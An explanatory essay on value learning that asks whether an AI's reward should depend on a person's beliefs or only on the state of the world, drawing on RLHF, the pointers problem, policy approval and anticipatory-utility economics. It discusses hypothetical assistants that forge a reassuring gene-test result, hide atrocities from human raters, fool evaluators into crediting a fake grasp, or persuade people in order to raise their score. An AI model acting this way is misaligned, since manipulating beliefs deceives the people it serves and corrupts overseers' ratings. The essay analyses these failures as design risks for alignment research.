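# Reward functions defined over a person's beliefs rather than over world states

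## Rewards over the world and rewards over beliefs

Value learning is the branch of AI research that studies how machines can learn what a person wants, instead of having a programmer specify it in advance. A learner uses the person's actions, or their comparisons of outcomes, to infer a reward function, which is a rule that assigns higher numbers to situations the person wants more. An assistant, which may be the same system as the learner, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

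Most reward functions depend only on the state of the world, such as whether the person is healthy or a friend is safe. Economists who study anticipation, self-image and guilt have argued that people also care about what they believe for its own sake. If these economists are right, a learner that ignores beliefs misses part of what the person wants. But if the reward function includes beliefs, an assistant can earn reward by changing the person's mind without changing the world.

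### How a learner arrives at a reward function

Nate Soares gave an early statement of the problem in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2015), a very capable machine would do what its program specifies, which could poorly match what its makers meant. Soares therefore looked at ways for a system to learn what to value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) formalises the standard picture. A person has a value function V(o) over outcomes o and reveals it through behaviour. The AI forms its own version, V′, and maximises that.

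Researchers can infer V′ from behaviour in several ways. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make a record of choices sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of it, a model with 360 million parameters that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They also stress that the method is limited because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

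The makers of chatbots mostly rely on comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the steps. A person sees two answers to one question and picks the better. The learner assumes that each answer x has a hidden reward r(x), and that the chance of picking answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

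With no gap the chance is 50 percent, and with a gap of 1 it is about 73 percent. The learner fits r to many such choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high r. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour, because it might otherwise exploit weaknesses in r.

The assistance game is a more abstract scheme in which the person and the assistant share one reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the person knows their current preference θ and acts on it. The assistant sees the person's action but never θ, and responds with its own action. The shared reward depends on both actions and on θ.

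In all these schemes, somebody has to decide what the reward may depend on before learning starts. These inputs include routes, answers, actions and preferences. They do not explicitly include the person's beliefs, although those beliefs shape every choice the learner sees.

### A gene, a test and a dread

Suppose a person has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene for an incurable disease, and a test would tell them whether they carry it. Their dread grows with b, the probability they assign to carrying the gene. The result would not change anything they do, because no treatment depends on it and their plans for work and family are fixed.

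The example resembles a real choice faced by people at risk of Huntington's disease, which damages movement, thought, mood and behaviour. A single altered copy of the gene is enough to put someone at risk, so each child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, a study of clinics that offer the predictive test, reports that many people at risk decide against it. Some worry about the effect on their children, some fear a bad result, and some have decided that they do not want to know. People who take the test often want to end the uncertainty or plan their lives. The example leaves out planning to isolate the effect of the belief. The disease is still incurable, but HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reported in November 2026 that the US drug regulator will rule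 by 1 May 2027 on what could become the first approved treatment designed to slow it.

People at risk sometimes describe the value of a belief quite exactly. In *Experiences of predictive genetic testing in inherited motor neuron disease*, an interview study of families with a different inherited condition, a participant identified as Aileen put the chance of having the gene at 70 or 80 percent. For Aileen, the remaining 20 or 30 percent was the difference between coping and being very depressed: "not knowing for sure allows me to have hope."

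### States, beliefs and evidence

A state, written s, is a way the world might be. The example has two states, carrier and non-carrier. A belief is the set of probabilities the person assigns to the states. With only two states, the single number b is enough to record it.

Bayes' rule determines how b should change when evidence comes in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early sign appears in 80 percent of carriers and 40 percent of non-carriers. Of 100 people at even risk, 50 are carriers, 40 of whom show the sign, and 50 are non-carriers, 20 of whom show it. So 40 of the 60 people with the sign are carriers, and someone who finds it should move from b = 1/2 to b = 2/3. Of the 40 people without the sign, 10 are carriers, so someone who looks for it and doesn't find it should move to b = 1/4.

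Now average the two possible beliefs, each weighted by its chance of coming about:

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

The average new belief equals the person's starting belief. The same is true of the decisive test, which moves b to 1 half the time and to 0 the other half. It is true in general because multiplying each new belief by the chance of the evidence that produces it gives the share of people who are carriers and see that evidence, and these shares add up to the total share of carriers.

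The two moves need not be equal in size. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) describe an analyst who starts out undecided about whether a trial succeeds exactly half the time or at an unknown rate. After five successes in a row, the analyst's probability for the unknown rate is 84 percent. A sixth success, which has an 80 percent chance, would raise it to about 90 percent, while a failure would lower it to about 60 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly.

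Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. In the study of persuasion, the same fact is called "Bayes plausibility". *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) traces its use there to Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, who in 2011 described an adviser as choosing among all the spreads of belief that average to the starting one. Bayes plausibility means that somebody who gives an event a 5 percent chance can expect to become certain of it only 5 percent of the time, as *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) points out. The person in the example would surely prefer b = 0.4 to b = 0.5, but a Bayesian cannot choose the lower number, because evidence can only spread the belief out around 0.5.

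Real people are only roughly Bayesian. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand forecasters who gave running probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their beliefs moved about 20 percent more than the reduction in their uncertainty could justify. Bayesian updating is best treated as a benchmark, and an assistant can shift a person's beliefs on average only where the person departs from it.

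### Three forms of reward

A state-based reward, u(s), depends only on the state of the world outside the person's beliefs. Beliefs still matter under u(s), but only because they help the person choose well. A belief-dependent reward, R(s, b), depends on both the world and what the person believes about it. In the extreme case, g(b), the reward depends only on the belief.

*Belief-Based Utility* (2018), a set of lecture slides by the economist Matthew Rabin, gives the example of food you have just eaten. Whether it is poisonous will matter a good deal to you later, but whether you think it is poisonous matters now, even if you are wrong. The reward u(s) depends only on whether the food is poisonous, g(b) only on what you believe about it, and R(s, b) on both.

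In the gene example, suppose the disease reduces reward by 100 and dread reduces it by 20 × b, so a person who believes the odds are even loses 10 to dread. Then u(s) is −100 for a carrier and 0 for anyone else, g(b) is −20b, and R(s, b) is their sum. Suppose also that this person carries the gene and that the assistant can repair it, which nobody can do yet. The table shows how much reward each act would add.

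| What the assistant does | u(s) | R(s, b) | g(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a forged negative result, which the person believes (b falls to 0) | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Repairs the gene and tells nobody (b stays at 0.5) | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| Repairs the gene and proves it to the person (b falls to 0) | +100 | +110 | +10 |

An assistant with reward g(b) has no reason to prefer the proven repair to the forgery. With R(s, b), it prefers the repair when one is possible and resorts to the forgery when one is not. The forgery is a mild case of wireheading, which means getting a high score by manipulating whatever measures success.

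Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, studies controllers that cannot see the state directly and must act on a belief about it. An ordinary reward, averaged over that belief, is always linear in the belief, because it is the sum of each state's probability times a fixed number. A belief-dependent reward can be any function of the belief. One of Molloy's examples measures how far the belief is from complete uncertainty. With two states, this reward is 0 at b = 0.5 and 1 at either end, so the decisive test raises it from 0 to 1 whatever the result, even though the average belief stays at 0.5. No reward of the form u(s) could give the test that value when the result doesn't change what the person does. Designers use belief-dependent rewards to reduce uncertainty in sensing systems and to increase it in privacy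 systems. The belief in Molloy's models is the controller's own running estimate, however, whereas value learning is concerned with the person's belief.

### Utility that passes through beliefs

Expected utility, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, also has beliefs in its formula. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of each state's utility multiplied by its probability. For the person in the example, counting only the disease, that is b × (−100), or −50 at even odds. Because the result changes with b, it is easily mistaken for a utility of belief.

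Expected utility depends on a person's beliefs, but it is not a reward over beliefs. Rabin's slides describe it as "beliefs over utility, not utility over beliefs." Suppose that the person takes the test and the result is positive. Expected utility drops from −50 to −100 when the envelope opens, but the person's genes haven't changed. The disease was always going to lower utility by 100, and −50 was a forecast made without knowing the result. Dread, however, does rise when the envelope opens, from 10 to 20, so a person who counts dread has lost something by opening it.

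The two quantities look similar because −100b and −20b are both linear in b, but they differ when b is wrong. In that case, −100b is a bad estimate of the harm from the disease, and learning the truth corrects it. The dread, −20b, is still what the person actually feels, because it depends only on what they believe.

A learner can also confuse what a person wants with the person's estimate of how good things are. *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by the AI researcher John Wentworth, describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is going on in a distant country. The person ranks that world low if some pictures show mass graves, but as high as a peaceful world if the pictures don't show the genocide. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. But the person cares about the victims, places no value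 on being ignorant, and is judging from incomplete pictures. The AI's mistake is to fit a reward to the person's estimate. A later summary, *the pointers problem distilled*, concludes more generally that an AI that relies solely on human rankings will optimise people's estimates of their values.

When a person at risk rates life higher after a reassuring letter from the clinic, a learner can explain the rating in at least two ways. The person may value the relief, or they may have lowered their estimate of the risk and be reporting that the future looks better. In the second case, a false letter has given them nothing they wanted. A learner that mistakes the second case for the first will treat reassuring letters as the goal. Wentworth's example is strong evidence that this mistake is possible and dangerous. It doesn't settle whether some people value some beliefs for their own sake, as Aileen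 seems to.

Both sides also care about something real, because beliefs sit in brains, and brains are part of the world. A complete description of the state would include what the person believes, so R(s, b) would be one more function of the state. Engineers in Molloy's field routinely solve problems with a hidden state by rewriting them so that the beliefs are the states. The dispute is over which parts of the world should count, and in particular whether the person's beliefs should count in their own right. Calling dread a feeling rather than a belief doesn't settle this, because as long as dread rises and falls with b, lowering b also lowers dread.

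### How economics dropped beliefs, and the positions now

The idea that beliefs please and hurt us is older than the idea that they only guide choice. Molnar and Loewenstein recount the history in *Thoughts and Players*. When Jeremy Bentham listed the sources of pleasure and pain that make up utility, most were states of mind rather than material things, including the pleasures of a good reputation, memory, expectation and relief. Adam Smith thought that people toil mainly so that others will notice and approve of them. Economists continued to write about such motives until the middle of the twentieth century, when they made their central model a person who maximises utility within limits of money and time. Food and housing fitted this model because they have prices and are easy to measure, but nobody knew the price of a belief or what limits a person faces in choosing one. Economists therefore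 kept beliefs only as the probabilities used to weight outcomes when calculating expected utility.

When economists dropped beliefs from utility, they also took a narrower view of the value of information. George Stigler assumed that information has value only so far as it improves decisions, which implies that a rational person never turns down free information. Declining a free gene test then makes no sense if the result could be of any use. Molnar and Loewenstein compare this neglect of beliefs to a man looking for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. From the late 1970s, some economists began to put beliefs back into utility, with better mathematics than Bentham had.

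Designers of value learners now face the same choice. Some hold that the reward should depend only on the world outside the person's beliefs, because people want their friends to be safe, not just to believe they are. Others answer that dread, pride and shame are a large part of how well a life goes, and that a learner that ignores them misrepresents what the person values. An intermediate position is to count a belief only if it is true or the person came to it honestly. The choice depends on whether a learner could ever infer from behaviour that someone values a belief, what an assistant would do to a person's mind if it were rewarded for what the person believes, and whether a comforting falsehood benefits the person who believes it.

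## The case for rewarding only the state of the world

Parents want their children to be safe. A parent who wrongly believes that a child is safe does not have what they want, and would be horrified to learn that an assistant had created the belief while leaving the child in danger. Those who favour a state-based reward think that most human wants are like this, and that beliefs are valuable only because they help people get what they want. The philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience on demand draws on the same intuition.

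What a person wants can happen, or fail to happen, without them ever finding out. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth mentions hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily. He later added the case of a customer who pays a company to etch their name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque just before launch, the customer has lost something they cared about and may never know. Expected utility can account for both cases because calculating it doesn't require the person to discover which state of the world is the true one.

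An AI that learns from people's rankings of pictures may end up hiding atrocities from them. Wentworth argues that having people rank descriptions of the AI's possible actions instead would solve this only if they were perfect reasoners with an accurate model of the world. People cannot trace all the effects of an action, and their models leave out some actions entirely, as a premodern thinker's would have left out genetic engineering.

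Behaviour can also fail to reveal what a person values, for a different reason. Suppose a person's total utility is a sum of separate terms, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …, and a choice affects only x₃. The person can decide by comparing values of f₃, so the choice carries no information about the other terms. For example, someone may care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai whom they will never affect, and their behaviour will not show it. Under the state-based view, the learner therefore has to learn a target that neither ratings nor behaviour fully reveals.

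### Separating what a person wants from what they believe

People also make mistakes, and a learner that treats a mistake as a preference will serve them badly. The usual remedy is to model each choice as depending on both a belief and a reward. The learner infers both, then passes only the reward to an assistant with better information.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early version. Their imaginary walker crosses a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. The walker chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility). The number α sets how reliably the walker picks the best move, and the expected utility uses the walker's own probabilities about which places are open. The walker may also give in to nearby temptations. Each candidate explanation specifies the walker's beliefs, tastes,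 weakness for temptation and α. The learner calculates how likely each candidate is to produce the observed path, then applies Bayes' rule.

In one case the walker takes a roundabout path to a vegetarian cafe while a noodle shop is closed. In an invented population of 400 such walkers, half believe the noodle shop is open, half know it is closed, and half of each group prefer noodles to the cafe's food. Of the 100 who prefer noodles and think the shop is open, 90 take the roundabout path. In each of the other three groups of 100, 10 do. That makes 120 walkers on the path, of whom 100 prefer noodles, so seeing a walker take it raises the probability that the walker prefers noodles from 50 to 83 percent. A learner built on the assumption that everyone knew the shop was closed would stay at 50 percent, because walkers who know this take the path equally often whichever food they prefer. The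 assistant acts on the preference for noodles but not on the false belief, and directs the walker to a noodle shop that is open.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same path. The three kinds of explanation they gave most often also scored highest in the model, including that the walker had headed for the noodle shop and found it closed. In another test, the walker chose a doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The model still assigned a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 people agreed. These results suggest that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but they don't show that the inferences are correct. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human guesses.

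People can also be wrong about how their own actions work. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft. Their program estimated what each player expected the controls to do, and these estimates explained the players' moves better than the real physics did. When a player pressed a key, the program inferred where the player expected the craft to go and took the action that would actually send it there.

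To learn those expectations, Reddy and colleagues needed tasks whose goals they already knew. With only one task, a learner can explain any move by supposing that the player thinks every key leads straight to the target. Using several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation. In principle the method can also run without known goals, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the players' beliefs too hard to recover. Hardly anyone can state the goal of a person's career or marriage in advance, as a designer can for a game, yet a value learner would be most useful in such cases.

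Evaluators who train chatbots and robots hold beliefs about the machine as well as the world. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. An evaluator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who doubts it will prefer the long road, although both want the passengers to arrive safely. In a study reported in the paper, changing human evaluators' beliefs about an agent's abilities also changed their stated preferences.

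They also proved that if an evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, compared with the belief that would produce the best training result, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one, so with γ = 0.9 the loss is at most ten times the misjudgement. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and a learner that fits all of them. The result gives designers a reason to tell evaluators what the machine can do, instead of only correcting for their errors afterwards.

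### Correcting an evaluator's ratings

An evaluator who misreads what an AI has done rewards the wrong thing. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but some evaluators watching on video gave it credit when it was only in front of the ball. Training on their ratings rewards what they believe happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating each rating as a judgment of the event the evaluator believed took place. Given that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, a learning algorithm can infer that the evaluator likes grasping, and reward real grasps from then on.

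Their theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. Each feature has a fixed value to the evaluator, and the learner's task is to find these values:

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

true return = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows the features, their actual strengths and the strengths the evaluator believes they have, but not their values. They characterise exactly the ambiguity that remains, which arises when two sets of values produce the same ratings but different true returns. This ambiguity disappears if every feature list that could really occur is a weighted sum of believed feature lists.

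One of their examples shows both outcomes. An evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes that any block has a hole, the ratings fit equally well with a reward that favors holes. A fifth block, with a hole that the evaluator does notice, resolves the ambiguity. In invented ratings, this block gets −15, and the block with the unnoticed hole, which looks merely valid, gets 5. Validity must then be worth 5 and a hole −20. The learner can work out that the block rated 5 is worth 5 − 20 = −15 by the evaluator's own standards, although the evaluator is still mistaken about it.

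This is the most attractive result for the state-based view, because it shows how a learner could overrule people's judgements without replacing their values. But it assumes that somebody knows what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by proving that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every pairing of true returns and ratings that the correct model can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

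As a substitute, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. A second version of the model would share the evaluator's blind spots. Designers might create it by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by going back to an earlier, less capable stage of its training. They would fit the values to the ratings using the version with blind spots, then apply those values using the full model. Lang and Forré call constructing the second version their "most precarious assumption" and had not tested the proposal. The proposal also requires evaluators to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time, since no model of their beliefs can recover a dislike that never affects a rating.

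The scheme assumes from the outset that reward depends on the state of the world. Its features describe what the AI did, and it treats the evaluator's beliefs only as a distortion to remove. If an evaluator gave high ratings partly because good news is pleasant to hear, the learner would attribute that pleasure to whatever the news was about.

### Wants that refer to nothing

All of these methods assume that the thing a person cares about exists in the world, where the assistant can improve it. Wentworth, who argues firmly for rewarding the true state of the world, also found the strongest counterexample to this assumption. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, no state of the world contains happy ghosts, so there is no state for u(s) to reward.

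The difficulty arises because people define what they value in terms of their own model of the world. They care about trees, friends and justice rather than arrangements of atoms, and they infer all of these from what they see and hear. An assistant that adopts a person's model will repeat that model's errors and predict badly, but if it uses a more accurate model, the thing the person cares about may not exist in it.

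Even if the ghosts are not real, the person's belief about them is, so an assistant looking for something to improve could easily settle on persuading the person that the ghosts are content. The AI researcher Abram Demski has described the same problem using the example of depression. Many psychologists think depression is a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden condition behind them. An assistant that tracked only the symptoms would have no variable called depression, and it should not try to convince people that depression has been cured.

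Demski's answer is to let people judge whose estimates to trust. Someone may reasonably think that an eminent psychiatrist can judge how depressed they are better than they can. Similarly, they could come to believe that an assistant's estimates track what they care about more closely than their own. The assistant's estimates have to be judged against the truth as the person conceives it, because an assistant judged against the person's own estimates could succeed by fooling the person.

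A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* offers a more formal repair. Because people learn, their picture of the world is better described as a loose framework that many detailed theories could fill in. If each theory comes with a translation back into the framework, a reward defined on the framework keeps its meaning as the person's theories change. A reward for a child's safety would keep its meaning under almost any change of theory, though one for the happiness of ghosts may not. A person whose whole morality rests on pleasing the spirits of dead ancestors might want help thinking through the discovery that there are no such spirits. The objection therefore leaves the state-based view intact for most ordinary wants, but it shows that some wants correspond to no real state of the world that an assistant could pursue.

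### Judging by the person's own probabilities

Two years before Wentworth's essay, Demski had questioned whether a learner should separate beliefs from values. His essay *Policy Alignment*, which first used the name "policy approval", starts from a result by the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. Roughly, a person who thinks an event very unlikely can behave exactly like a person who thinks it more likely but cares less about its outcome. A 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing 100 both contribute an expected loss of 10. If a learner can infer only the product of probability and value from behaviour, it may get the value wrong when it tries to keep the value and discard the probability.

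Demski proposes to leave the product whole. A standard value learner picks the action a that maximises

Σ P_assistant(s | a) × U_person(s)

whereas Demski's assistant maximises

Σ P_person(s | a) × U_person(s)

P(s | a) is the probability of state s if the assistant takes action a. Suppose a drug is worth 100 to a patient if it works, and otherwise harms them, which is worth −50. The patient gives it a 20 percent chance of working, for an expected value of 20 − 40 = −20. The assistant puts the chance at 90 percent, for an expected value of 90 − 5 = 85. The value learner gives the drug because it uses the assistant's estimate, while Demski's assistant uses the patient's estimate and does not give it.

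This is still a state-based reward. The assistant uses the patient's probabilities to estimate how good an action is, but it assigns utility to states. Changing the patient's mind earns no reward as long as the assistant keeps using the probabilities the patient had beforehand. If it used the patient's later probabilities, it could raise its score by persuading the patient.

Demski gives three cases in which a value learner goes wrong even though it knows the person's utilities perfectly. In the most practical one, which resembles the drug example, an AI's probabilities favour a plan that people expect to end badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. In another, an AI that starts with almost no information about our world might bargain with beings in a universe it considers more probable than ours, and pursue alien values on Earth in return.

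The remaining case is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A being that reliably predicts choices uses a digit of pi to choose whether to ask for $10 or offer a large prize. It gives the prize only to those who would have paid if asked. A person who does not know the digit wants an AI assistant that would pay. But an assistant with a million digits of pi in memory already knows the being will ask for money, so it refuses. Demski concedes that this example will not persuade readers who think one should refuse anyway.

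Critics who replied beneath the essay pointed to cases that favour the value learner. In one, an AI knows the winning lottery numbers but has no time to explain how. They argued that it should buy the ticket, even though its owner would think the purchase a waste. Demski answers that this depends on whether the owner considers the AI reliable about lotteries. An owner who does would approve of a policy of buying in such cases, but one who has good reason to think the AI deluded should not want it to act on the delusion.

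Another critic wanted an assistant because it would be smarter than its owner, and saw no point in one that deferred to the owner's guesses. *Policy Alignment* allows the assistant to search through more plans than the person could, and to use the probabilities of any method that the person trusts more than their own judgement. It is less clear that the assistant would tell people surprising truths. Judged by the person's present probabilities, a particular unexpected answer is probably wrong, so the assistant may have no reason to give it. If the assistant could win approval by explaining itself first, it could change the standard it is judged by. Demski promised to attempt a proof on the first point and left the second largely open.

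One commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI uses its own probabilities but asks for clarification whenever its choice departs too far from what the person would approve. This seems the most sensible way to handle the example of the patient and the drug. The patient can learn why the assistant is confident and correct it if it has misunderstood them.

### What becomes of dread and pride

A defender of u(s) has to explain why people suffer from dread and take pleasure in pride. One answer is that these feelings are side effects. A person who is proud of being kind wanted to be kind, and the pride came with it. In slides on theories of reward, de Font Reaulx argues that if the feeling were the goal, love and science would be mere means to it, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. Yet people regard compulsive doomscrolling, which comes close to pressing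 such a button, as a disorder, and can resist it when they reflect.

A related answer treats feelings as fallible evidence. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people have to learn what they value, using the reward signals in their brains as evidence. Their follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares those signals to a screen through which people see their values. On this account, dread before a gene test is a sign that the person cares about their health. An assistant that removed the dread with a forged result would change the signal without improving the person's health.

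Both answers work well for pride in being kind, but they are less convincing for the person with a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene, who cannot use the result for anything. A state-based reward that counts only the disease gives the same value to taking the test and to refusing it, so the assistant would announce the result for any small reason, such as tidier medical records. If the person objected, the learner would have to treat the objection as an error, yet Aileen, who said that not knowing left room for hope, does not sound confused about the odds.

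The remaining answer is to count dread as a harm in itself, like pain. Dread is a brain state that keeps people awake, and an assistant can treat it with company or medicine without changing what the person believes. This is humane, and few defenders of the state-based view would reject it. But a defender who counts dread this way has accepted R(s, b), and needs another rule to stop the assistant from forging a negative test result, which may relieve dread faster and with less effort than company or medicine.

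## The case for counting hope and dread

Many of the events people care about most are much shorter than the wait for them. Somebody may look forward to a week's holiday for six months, or dread an hour's operation for six weeks. Economists call these feelings anticipatory utility, and divide them into savouring (the pleasure of expecting something good) and dread (the distress of expecting something bad). If these feelings are part of how well a life goes, a learner that ignores them will misinterpret some ordinary choices.

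### A kiss in three days

The economist George Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to get a kiss from a film star of their choice, and the most they would pay to avoid a non-lethal electric shock. He told them to treat each event as certain, and they named a price for it happening immediately and after each of five delays. *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) reports the average prices as multiples of each student's price for the immediate event.

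| Delay | Getting the kiss | Avoiding the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

The students also priced gaining $4, losing $4 and losing $1,000. They would pay less for these outcomes the longer the delay, as economists expect.

Ordinary discounting says that people value an event less the later it comes. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides, writes the price as a product:

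price = D(delay) × v(event)

Here v is how good or bad the event is and D is the discount for waiting. Dividing the delayed price by the immediate one cancels v and leaves D, so the ratio at each delay should be the same for the kiss, the shock and the money. Instead, a ten-year delay multiplies the price by 0.64 for the kiss and 1.84 for the shock. No single D can match both ratios, even one that lets people prefer to wait.

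The survey was small and the choices were hypothetical. The standard error on the three-day kiss is 0.49, so the exact height of the peak means little. But Loewenstein cited experiments with real shocks that gave similar results. He also asked 37 people how much they would need, paid immediately, to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year's time. Only two wanted less for the later date.

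Savouring explains why a person might prefer to delay the kiss. In a simple version from Bushong's slides, a person enjoys the event and also gets a fraction φ of that enjoyment in the period just before it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period and φ = 0.4, a kiss worth 1 if it happens now is worth 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 if delayed by one period, 1.17 if delayed by two and 1.05 if delayed by three. The value rises and then falls with delay, even though the person always discounts the future. If the event is an electric shock, the same calculation makes a short wait worse than no wait.

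In Loewenstein's own model, the feeling lasts for the whole wait and grows as the day approaches. The model predicts that people will postpone pleasures and get pains over with quickly mainly when these are brief and easy to picture. People would still put off a lasting loss, such as the loss of a leg, for as long as they can. The kiss was a good test because it is brief and vivid, and because other reasons for waiting hardly apply to it. Three days of preparation can't add much to a kiss from a film star, and such kisses won't become scarcer in that time.

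Loewenstein noted that an observer who ignored anticipation would attribute the whole effect to the discount rate. Suppose a learner with a state-based reward does this after seeing only the immediate and three-day prices of the kiss. The price grows by 21 percent a day, so the learner values a kiss a month away at about 320 times an immediate one, and the assistant keeps postponing it. More data would correct this error by letting the learner fit separate discount curves to kisses, shocks and money, and its predictions might then be quite good.

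The assistant would still be wrong about why the student prefers to wait. It would conclude that a kiss on Thursday is better than a kiss on Monday, and it might arrange one for Thursday as a surprise. The student would then get the kiss without the three days of looking forward to it.

The answers to Loewenstein's restaurant question are harder for the state-based view to explain. Of 37 students, 84 percent preferred to have dinner at a fancy French restaurant next weekend rather than this weekend. He then added a lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, and 57 percent preferred the French dinner this weekend. At least 41 percent of the students must have switched, even though the lobster dinner was the same in both options. A reward that values each weekend separately and adds up the results cannot produce the switch. Loewenstein explains that the lobster already gives people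 something to look forward to on the second weekend, so they are willing to have the French dinner early. The choices are also consistent with a state-based reward that favors spacing out treats.

Savouring also occurs in daily life. Kumar (2014), in *Waiting for Merlot*, combined questionnaires about planned purchases, a large study that sampled people's experiences, and news stories about people queueing to buy things. Buyers valued anticipation, usually more for experiences than for possessions. Vichiengior, Ackermann and Palmer (2025), in *When waiting makes sense*, still describe the mental mechanisms behind anticipation as little known.

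### Feelings about a future that might go either way

Loewenstein's students knew what was coming, so their beliefs matched what would happen. A reward function over whole histories of the world, including the waiting, could therefore reproduce their prices without including beliefs. This no longer works when the future is uncertain, because a person who wrongly expects a bad diagnosis still dreads it.

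In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy published a model for uncertain futures, called psychological expected utility, and later work on health anxiety builds on it. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, work through a simple two-period version. In the first period the person decides whether to seek news, updates their belief by Bayes' rule and picks the plan that looks best. In the second period the outcome arrives. What the person feels in the first period depends on the outcome they then expect:

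feeling now = f(expected outcome later, given what the person knows)

Before seeking news, the person works out how they would feel after each possible result and averages those feelings, weighted by probability. This is ordinary expected utility, except that the outcomes are states of mind. Caplin and Leahy's original model also counts ordinary pleasures in the first period, but Barigozzi and Levaggi drop those pleasures to keep the algebra short.

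A person who feels hope and dread can change their mind without learning anything new. Bushong's example is a $10,000 holiday that is well worth the price if the buyer counts the months of looking forward to it, but not nearly worth it otherwise. Suppose the buyer can cancel up to 24 hours before the trip and get back all but $50. On the last evening they can cancel, the anticipation is over and the refund is worth more to them than the trip, so they cancel. If they foresee this, they can't look forward to the trip, so they never book. If refunds aren't available, they book, enjoy the wait and take the trip.

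A learner with a state-based reward would conclude from the first case that this person does not want the holiday, and from the second that they do. It has no good way to reconcile these conclusions, because removing an option to cancel should not make anyone more eager to buy. An assistant trying to be helpful would probably pick the refundable ticket, and this person would then miss the holiday. Loewenstein describes a milder version, in which children save their Halloween sweets until they go stale, then throw them away.

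### How the shape of dread decides whether people want to know

The gene test's result cannot change any plan, so whether a person wants it depends on how their average dread after the test compares with their dread of not knowing. Suppose dread is 10 for someone certain they carry the gene and 0 for someone certain they don't. At even odds, the test leads to each level half the time, so average dread afterwards is 5, regardless of how much dread a person feels when uncertain. The dread of not knowing depends on how dread grows with b, the probability the person assigns to carrying the gene.

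| Dread at belief b | Dread without the test (b = 0.5) | Average dread after the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10b | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 10b² | 2.5 | 5 | Refuses the test |
| 10√b | 7.1 | 5 | Takes the test |

Linear dread therefore cannot explain why anyone turns a test down. If dread is 10b², the person is fairly calm at even odds and most of the dread comes as the bad outcome approaches certainty, so a test risks making a tolerable state of mind much worse. This seems to fit Aileen, who preferred the hope of not knowing. At her odds of about 75 percent, dread is 5.6 without a test and averages 7.5 with one. If dread is 10√b, uncertainty already causes most of the misery, so the person wants to end it by taking the test.

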